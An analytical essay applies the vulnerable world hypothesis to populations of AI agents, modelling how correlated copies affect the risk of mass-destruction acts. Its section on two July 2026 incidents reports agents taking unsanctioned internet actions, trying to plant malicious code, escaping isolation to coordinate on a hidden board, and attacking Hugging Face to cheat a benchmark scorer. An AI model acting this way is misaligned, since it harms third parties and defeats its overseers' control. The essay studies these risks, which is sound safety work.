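# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Applied to Populations of AI Agents

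## The hypothesis and the case of many AI agents

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technological progress will eventually produce a capability that devastates civilization by default, unless policing and global governance first become far stronger than they are today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which seems to be the first detailed analysis of it. The actors in his analysis are people and states, but a growing share of the world's actors may soon be AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. Several steps of Bostrom's argument depend on facts about human beings, and some of those steps may fail when the actor that might use a destructive technology is an AI agent.

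### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees little sign of care or wisdom in how societies choose what to invent.

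A black ball, in Bostrom's sense, ruins the civilization that invents it. The inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia only in a looser sense, because those peoples did not invent them. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so a black ball could be an ideology or an institutional design as well as a machine.

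Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes", in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In the actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce, and by Bostrom's count only nine states have nuclear weapons.

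Szilard could not have kept that secret for long. Few physicists would have stopped publishing if he had asked them to without explaining why, and explaining why would have spread the method. If a government had banned physics research, expelled students would have guessed at the reason, and scientists in other countries would have found the method anyway. Governments could not have confiscated the materials either, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists, or people who just wanted to see what would happen. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and stop using glass and electricity, and a brutal surveillance regime holds together what remains of society.

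*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), adds a calculation that makes the real world's margin of safety look thinner. One kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, or about $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity. An American B83 thermonuclear bomb costs less, at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Nuclear weapons are therefore not expensive because of the energy they release. The world is protected by the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which is a fact of physics that nobody chose.

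### The exact claim

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out illegal acts by individuals and small groups, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
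- Limited global governance: the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Diverse motives: there is a large population of actors, individuals as well as states, with "a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many of them act largely out of self-interest. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

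Civilizational devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by perhaps 15 percent in the Great Depression. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at human extinction, but he chose a lower bar because he wanted to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He reasons that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

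Because of the word "unless", the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous capability, and it closes if an affordable protection arrives. In between, the world may still get through if it changes its institutions in time.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by the route from the invention to the damage.

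In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings about devastation. "Easy nukes" is his example.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a hypothetical Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines and nobody could detect a launch in time, so the superpower that attacked first would expect to escape retaliation.

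In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up to devastation. An example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk accidentally devastates civilization, even if the actors are well coordinated. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that sets off a self-sustaining conversion of ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the Earth. Physicists think this is extremely unlikely, but calculations can contain errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes would contribute.

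Bostrom lists four possible stabilizers, changes that would keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe: restricting technological development; ensuring that there is no large population of actors with a wide, recognizably human range of motives; establishing extremely effective preventive policing; and establishing effective global governance.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He places the two hypotheses at the ends of a continuum.

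Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain coated in a thin layer of oxide, to show how hard it is for inhabitants to tell which kind of world they live in. Fire is unknown there and would seem impossible to anyone who knew little chemistry. Someone who knew more could make a little oxygen and ignite the sands with an intense spark, and the burning magnesium would then take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. This invented example is not evidence about Earth, but it weakens the argument that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. Nielsen points out that very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while a designer who understands the material knows which ones to try.

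### AI as the black ball and AI as the one who holds it

AI comes up several times in Bostrom's paper, always as something that people build or use. He lists it with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to use them destructively. In an endnote, he describes a race to develop machine superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer in such a race might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who accepts more risk. His sketch of a total surveillance state also uses AI to interpret the video.

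The passages about weapons and races bear on whether AI is itself a black ball. AI could be one without any other invention, because AI systems that controlled enough robots and infrastructure could cut people off from food and power using machines much like those that exist now.

Applying the hypothesis to a population of AI agents raises the question of what the agents would do if some other black ball, such as an easily made pathogen, came within their reach. This is separate from whether AI is itself a black ball, and the two questions can have different answers. AI might never attack anyone by its own means but still make a pathogen available to many more actors. It might also be a black ball because of the power it gives to whoever controls it, even if no agent ever has reason to use a pathogen. AI systems may also invent a black ball or help defend against one, and these roles affect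 whether a black ball would be used insofar as they change what the actors can do or have reason to do.

In a talk about why experts disagree over superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system escapes control. He says many people find a rogue system implausible and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk as a result. His point holds for AI agents as users of a black ball, because even a perfectly obedient agent is dangerous if the person it obeys wants a deadly pathogen.

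### What counts as a population of agents

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not require AI agents to have a will, though words such as "act" and "autonomous" suggest one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, uses "autonomy" to mean only technical automation without a human in the loop, and the hypothesis requires no more than that. A system that carries out the steps of an attack counts as an actor whether or not it is conscious.

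An agent population is many AI agents running at once. There are at least four ways to count it: by instances (separate running sessions), by models (the trained systems that the instances are copies of), by the developers that trained those models, or by principals (the people, firms and states the agents act for). These counts can differ greatly because software is easy to copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances.

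Suppose a developer runs two models as 50 million instances for 10 million customers. The number of instances is relevant to how much work an attacker could get done, and the number of customers is relevant to whose interests conflict. But if agents built from the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation (correlated behavior), the number of separate decisions might be closer to two. A regulator who wanted to shut down the whole population would need to contact only one company.

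The number of AI agent products is currently small. The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents. Developers in the United States made 21 of them, and developers in China made 5. But each entry is a product, which can run as any number of sessions.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many sessions the hardware will allow. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips, from 2025 through 2027. They then calculate how many chips that memory can supply and multiply by the number of sessions each chip can run. They find that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to roughly 33 million to 167 million sessions if each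 employee works forty hours a week. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion sessions.

These figures describe capacity. Data centers may open late, and Li and Bye doubt whether demand will grow fast enough to keep so many agents busy. An agent that can run without a break may also still need help to do good work. In November 2026 the research organization Epoch AI, which also published Li and Bye's estimate, reported a test of six models on real tasks from its own office. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is a reason to doubt that today's agents could carry out a long and difficult project unaided, but the standard for an employee differs from what a destructive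 project would require, and Bostrom's Type-1 cases are by definition those in which destruction is easy.

### Three kinds of population

How a population of agents would treat a black ball depends on the agents' goals and on whether they act together. An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that neither its developer nor its principal intended.

Misaligned agents may coordinate, in which case they behave much like a single actor present in many places. Hammond and colleagues call it collusion when agents cooperate in settings where people want them to compete, and they warn that a group of agents could acquire dangerous goals or capabilities that no member has on its own.

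Misaligned agents may also fail to coordinate, so that each pursues its unintended goals separately and they get in one another's way. This can happen even when agents share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull to the left. Both copies aimed to clear the road. The untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations and the trained pair in 31 of 40. The models, versions of GPT-3.5, are old by now, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. If they are right, a population of misaligned agents that share a goal could become coordinated simply by becoming more capable.

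The agents may also faithfully serve competing principals. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an extreme case in which developers build AI that does what its user intends, more and more users acquire systems able to improve themselves, and eventually one user tells his system to hide, grow stronger and take over. The argument depends on assuming that nothing stops the spread of these systems and that a hidden system can outgrow the many systems defenders would run against it. The essay acknowledges that many people are more hopeful, partly because AI could also strengthen network security.

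A real population would probably be a mixture, with most agents doing roughly what their principals want and some fraction not.

### Why motives are the feature to watch

AI could alter all three features of the semi-anarchic default condition. It affects policing and governance through the institutions that adopt it, but it changes the distribution of motives directly, by adding nonhuman actors.

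Faithful agents change the range of motives least. They act on their principals' motives, so the greedy majority and the small apocalyptic residual stay the same, but each principal can get more done. Bostrom infers that an apocalyptic residual exists from "the diversity of human character and circumstance", because among enough people, somebody will choose almost any act, however self-defeating. That inference does not carry over to misaligned agents, whose motives come from training. The fraction of them willing to use a black ball might be zero, or it might be nearly all of them. Nielsen also worries that a phrase in the definition such as "diverse motivations" may have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans. For instance, Bostrom's residual acts "even at high cost to themselves", and it is hard to say what a high cost would be to a session that ends when its task does.

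If agents with uniform and inhuman motives gained most of the world's power, civilization would leave the default condition as literally defined, because the actors who mattered would no longer have a recognizably human range of motives, but it would not necessarily be safer. Bostrom calls the world stabilized only if it leaves the condition in a way that keeps the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe, and replacing human motives with unknown ones would not ensure that.

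The four types of vulnerability depend on motives to different degrees. A Type-1 vulnerability requires someone with very unusual values, and becomes dangerous because so many people have access that at least one is bound to have such values. Type-2a and Type-2b involve incentives that almost any normal person or government would act on, so the question for agents is whether they would act on the same incentives. Type-0 requires only that someone be willing to go ahead after an ordinary amount of checking, even if no one has any ill will.

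## How many independent actors a population of AI agents contains

Bostrom's argument for Type-1 vulnerabilities depends on a large number of people who differ from one another. In "easy nukes", devastating civilization takes hundreds of people who each destroy at least one city, because someone who could build a bomb fairly easily would still struggle to carry hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. Bostrom says that the existence of so many willing people "almost follows from the law of large numbers", provided that any randomly selected person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it. In a large sample, the law implies, the share of people with a trait is close to the probability of having it. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of acting, about 8,000 would act.

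In its basic form, the law applies to independent cases. People are roughly independent, but Bostrom notes that after a first nuclear attack the idea would be on everybody's mind, which would make further attacks more likely. Sessions of a single AI model are much less independent because they all run on the same trained parameters. If one session would use a black ball, that is strong evidence that the next would too.

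### A million independent actors

Let p be the chance that an actor who has the means to use a black ball does so in a given period, and let N be the number of such actors. If the actors are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million and N is one million, this chance is 63 percent. The figures for p and for correlation in these models are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for acts of mass destruction.

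The 63 percent chance of at least one act is the chance of devastation only if a single act can cause it. One act is enough in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, where the release of a pathogen kills billions. If devastation instead requires 300 separate acts, as in "easy nukes", a million independent actors would produce one act on average, and the chance of 300 is about 1 in 10^615. The chance reaches about 50 percent only if the population grows to 300 million, which is within the range of Li and Bye's estimates of how many agents the hardware could run at once.

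### A million copies

A simple way to model copies is to treat training as a random draw of a number q, which all the copies share and nobody knows in advance. Each copy then acts with probability q, independently of the others. If q comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, this is the beta-binomial model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of language models, similarly assumes that the models' answers fail independently of one another but at a hidden rate that they share.

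In the beta-binomial model, the average propensity is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two copies is 1/(a + b + 1). For an average of one in a million and a correlation of 0.01, a is 0.000099 and b is just under 99.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong for an act this rare. The chance that any given copy acts starts at one in a million. If another copy has already acted, the chance rises to about one in a hundred, because the copies' shared propensity to act is then probably high. If 1,000 copies have refrained, the chance that the next one acts falls to about one in 11 million. After i copies have refrained, the next one refrains with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i). Multiplying these probabilities for all one million copies gives a 99.91 percent chance that none of them acts. The chance that at least one copy acts is therefore about 0.09 percent, compared with 63 percent for independent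 actors.

The average number of acts is still one, so the acts must come in clusters. If any copy acts, about 1,100 do on average. Fewer than 60 copies act in half of these cases, but at least 300 do in about a third of them. The overall chance of at least 300 acts is therefore about 0.03 percent, far higher than for independent actors.

So correlation reduces the risk of devastation when one act is enough to cause it and increases the risk when many acts are needed. With these numbers, copies become more dangerous than independent actors once devastation takes six or more acts.

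The benefit depends heavily on the form of the correlation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a different model, in which all the agents behave identically with some probability, such as 0.01, and decide independently the rest of the time. At that value, with the same average propensity and correlation as before, the chance that at least one agent acts is 62.6 percent, barely less than for independent actors. The chance that at least 300 act is one in 100 million, and in that case all million act. The beta-binomial model fits better if training gives every copy the same lasting disposition. The other model fits better if copies usually differ and only a rare event makes them respond alike. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the 0.09 percent figure is not very reassuring.

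Bostrom's inference that devastation is nearly certain in a large population does not carry over to copies of one model. His definition of a Type-1 vulnerability requires that devastation be extremely likely, which a large enough human population ensures. For copies in the beta-binomial model, increasing the population from one million to 300 million raises the chance of at least one devastating act only from 0.09 to 0.15 percent. The propensity that training happens to produce matters much more, and developers get a new random draw of it whenever they train a new model.

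### What makes copies differ

Copies of a model can serve different principals. If each copy is faithful to its principal, there are roughly as many independent actors as principals, and Bostrom's argument applies to those principals as before.

Agents with unintended goals can also diverge. An unusual prompt may lead one session to an act that another session, given a different prompt, would never consider. Customers may fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), which changes its parameters. An agent with lasting memory may carry conclusions from one task into the next, so two agents that began as copies can become different.

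We can see the effect of such differences by dividing the million copies into equal groups, each with its own propensity drawn from the same beta distribution as before.

| Groups with separate propensities | Chance of at least one act | Chance of at least 300 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 21% | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 (all independent) | 63% | practically zero |

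As the population becomes more diverse, the chance of at least one act rises steadily, while the chance of 300 acts rises at first and then falls. Both chances are higher with ten groups than with one, because there are ten chances of drawing a bad propensity and each group is still large enough to commit 300 acts by itself. This is worrying because a market in which a few developers each run a huge number of copies resembles the ten-group case.

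Communication can make agents more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of up to 30 agents answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On arithmetic problems, 30 agents that debated gave about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. Without any real exchange of answers, the figure was about 6. Mixing models from different families was the only change they tested that raised the maximum variety. They worked mostly with small models, and agreeing on an arithmetic answer is much easier than agreeing to commit a crime. Still, their result is a reason not to count agents that talk to each other as separate actors.

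### The least cautious judgment

An agent with good motives can still release something dangerous if it underestimates the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good and can each take an initiative that affects all the others. If each relies on its own judgment, the group will take the initiative more often than is best, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. This happens because one agent in favor is enough, so the least cautious agent decides for everyone. In "easy nukes", a scientist who opposed the ban on physics research might publish the secret because they sincerely believed that openness was worth the risk.

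*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder often overpays because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose publishing a result would do one unit of net harm, and each agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single agent would mistakenly favor publishing 16 percent of the time. With five agents whose errors are independent, at least one would favor it 58 percent of the time. Five copies that all made the same error would favor it only 16 percent of the time, but when they did, none would object. A population with several different models makes more separate judgments, so at least one is more likely to be reckless.

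The unilateralist's curse is weaker for agents that know about it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly assume it affects every group of agents. An agent can ask why others with the same opportunity have held back, and demand stronger evidence before it acts. A comment on that essay discusses a rule for agents with the same beliefs, in which each acts with a small probability chosen to give the right overall chance that any of them acts. Copies might be good at this, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. But they would have to know how many of them face the same choice, and a session often can't find out.

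Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents remedy the unilateralist's curse by conforming to the judgment of the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support this remedy, and quotes their concession on this point. The objection is reasonable for ordinary innovations, many of which would have failed a vote. It is less persuasive for black balls, because there are no historical examples of them.

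### How alike language models are

Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of agents, which is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them. For a million copies with a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is about 100, and adding more copies barely changes it.

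That number is useful for estimating averages but misleading for estimating the chance of a rare act. If 100 independent actors each had a one-in-a-million chance of committing the act, the chance that at least one would do so would be 0.01 percent. The beta-binomial model gives a chance about nine times as high, equivalent to that of roughly 900 independent actors.

Measured correlations between different models are far above 0.01, at least for errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how sentences relate to one another, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. In one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 items, when we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so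 human errors also overlap, but less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among AI judges, with a panel of 16 from five model families equivalent to about 4.7 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and, separately, 349 models on about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first comparison and 42 percent in the second, compared with 33 and 13 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, a market with several leading developers may contain fewer independent judgments than its number of brands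 suggests.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

There is a little evidence in the other direction. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested two models on reading hazard codes and calculated that, if their failures were independent, both should have failed in about three of the same runs. The two never failed in the same run. But one model failed on only one of the seven substances and the other on only three, so even if the substances they failed on were unrelated, there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap.

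Even when models are strongly correlated on average, one may behave differently from the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. Likewise, a population of AI agents with a high average correlation might include one model that would use a black ball when the others would not.

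Studies of open-ended writing have the same limitation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked more than 70 models open-ended questions and reported that different models' answers were, on average, 71 to 82 percent similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the earlier study had compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions and had collected no answers from people. Two answers to the same question will look alike even when they express different ideas. After allowing for this, Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity but concluded that the published evidence did not establish a hivemind.

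*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added the missing human comparison and found that most pairs of models were more similar to each other than people were. But repeated answers from one model were even more alike, with an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Switching models therefore adds some variety, as the group calculation assumes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone reliably made answers more diverse, which supports the idea that different prompts weaken correlation. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river, but the rest varied widely. Much of this variation came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. For a rare act such as using a black ball, these uncommon responses matter more than the common one.

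### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents give more direct evidence, because the agents in them took harmful actions that nobody had authorized. The first occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

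Of the ten runs that contained an unsanctioned action, nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were 21 percent of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3 percent of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The 44 runs with the other five models contained no such actions. If all seven models had been equally prone to them, Mythos 5 would have accounted for three or four of the ten runs. This suggests that some models are more prone to unsanctioned actions than others, as the beta-binomial model assumes. But most Mythos 5 runs contained none, so identical parameters did not produce identical behavior.

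The ten runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind.

In the second incident, agents communicated extensively. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

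The 700 decisions to attack were not independent. About 95 percent of the agents were instances of a single internal research model. A few agents coordinated much of the work, and one of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Bostrom expected a first nuclear attack to give other people the idea, and messages about this attack had a similar effect on other agents within hours.

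Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This shows that agents will sometimes put a shared project ahead of their own success, though they are far from an apocalyptic residual. However, Wijk and colleagues mention one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to participate.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues has significant limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model themselves. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all chosen because the agents had used the board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, so the transcripts cannot show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have responded to an invitation. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. The model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled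 them.

### Why these rates are not estimates of p

Neither 10 in 122 nor 700 in 1,200 is a suitable value of p for mass destruction, because both are rates of much less harmful acts under conditions that made those acts more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In the OpenAI case, many agents had impossible tasks. Agents in both incidents were trying to complete or cheat a test, and AISI is unsure when its agents understood that they were affecting real people. An agent that cheats on a test might still refuse to help kill anyone, particularly if its developer has trained it to refuse. The rates also don't measure how many agents would have the means to cause mass destruction.

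Small tests would not reveal a rate as low as one in a million. If testers saw no destructive act in 122 independent runs, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 2.4 percent. They would need about three million such runs to lower that limit to one in a million. The rate also varies with the prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployment with a million queries has to account for the one query in a million that produces the worst behavior. It estimates such cases by fitting a trend to the ten prompts in a test that were most likely to produce the behavior, so its forecasts depend on which prompts the test included.

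Testing works better against the danger specific to copies. For 300 of a million copies to act, their shared propensity must be around 3 in 10,000, and 10,000 test runs would have a 95 percent chance of revealing a propensity that high. People can't be tested this way, because testing one person reveals little about the next. Testing copies works only if they behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. If a model can detect that it is being tested, all its copies may behave well in tests for that reason and still be dangerous elsewhere.

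## When mass destruction becomes easy

A person or an agent willing to use a black ball still needs the means. For a Type-1 vulnerability, the expected harm in a year is the product of four factors: the number of actors with the means, the share of them who try, the share of attempts that succeed, and the harm each success does. In an invented example, 100,000 groups could make some weapon, one in 10,000 of them tries each year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success kills 50,000 people. An average year would have ten attempts, one success and 50,000 deaths. Multiplying any one factor by ten would multiply the expected deaths by ten, but some factors matter more than others to whether civilization survives.

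### Moderately easy nukes and moderately easy bio-doom

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", the team makes one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom doubts that this quite amounts to a civilizational vulnerability, because most cities could escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team makes a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, and he thinks somebody would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

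With the invented numbers above, one bomb would go off each year on average. Killing 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, would take 24,000 bombs. With the pathogen, one success is enough. Ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a 65 percent chance of at least one success in the first year and a 96 percent chance within three years. Bostrom therefore counts a technology as a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes a moderate harm extremely easy or an extreme harm moderately easy.

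Counting the deaths from each bomb may understate the danger, because a small attack by a rogue group could escalate into a major nuclear exchange. Nielsen (2025) raises this possibility in *ASI existential risk* and recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, spoke of a bomb-making method so simple that he did not want to describe it. At least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get. An AI agent could supply a design but not the plutonium, so agents matter most where know-how is the main obstacle, as may be the case in biology.

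### What a novice can do with borrowed skill

A destructive person might use an agent's skill, or an agent might itself belong to the apocalyptic residual. Access to agents' skills gives more actors the means to cause mass destruction, partly because agents can replace accomplices. Each of Bostrom's two scenarios requires five people, and a plotter who recruits four others risks being reported. If each recruit had a 20 percent chance of going to the police, the plot would stay secret only 41 percent of the time. A lone plotter who used agents instead would avoid that risk, though the agents' developer might notice what he was doing.

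*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The randomized trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, all with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their target was a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off.

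The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

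The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

If 6.6 percent of novices can complete the core tasks with the internet but without AI, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 15 will. In a case like bio-doom, where one success is enough, that starting rate could matter more than a factor of 1.4. But completing these tasks is far from making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

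### Whether physical work is still the bottleneck

The trial seems to support the view that physical work limits how much AI can help a would-be attacker. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice, and a chatbot may be a poor way to teach it. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

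Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later analyzed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also report that 2026 models recommend the right materials and methods where the mid-2025 models recommended the wrong ones. If bad advice was holding novices back, newer models might help them much more. But nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, and beginners may not be able to follow even accurate advice.

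Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgment on their own and their co-authors' experience. The trial partly supports it, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But far fewer people in either group managed the DNA assembly or the virus production.

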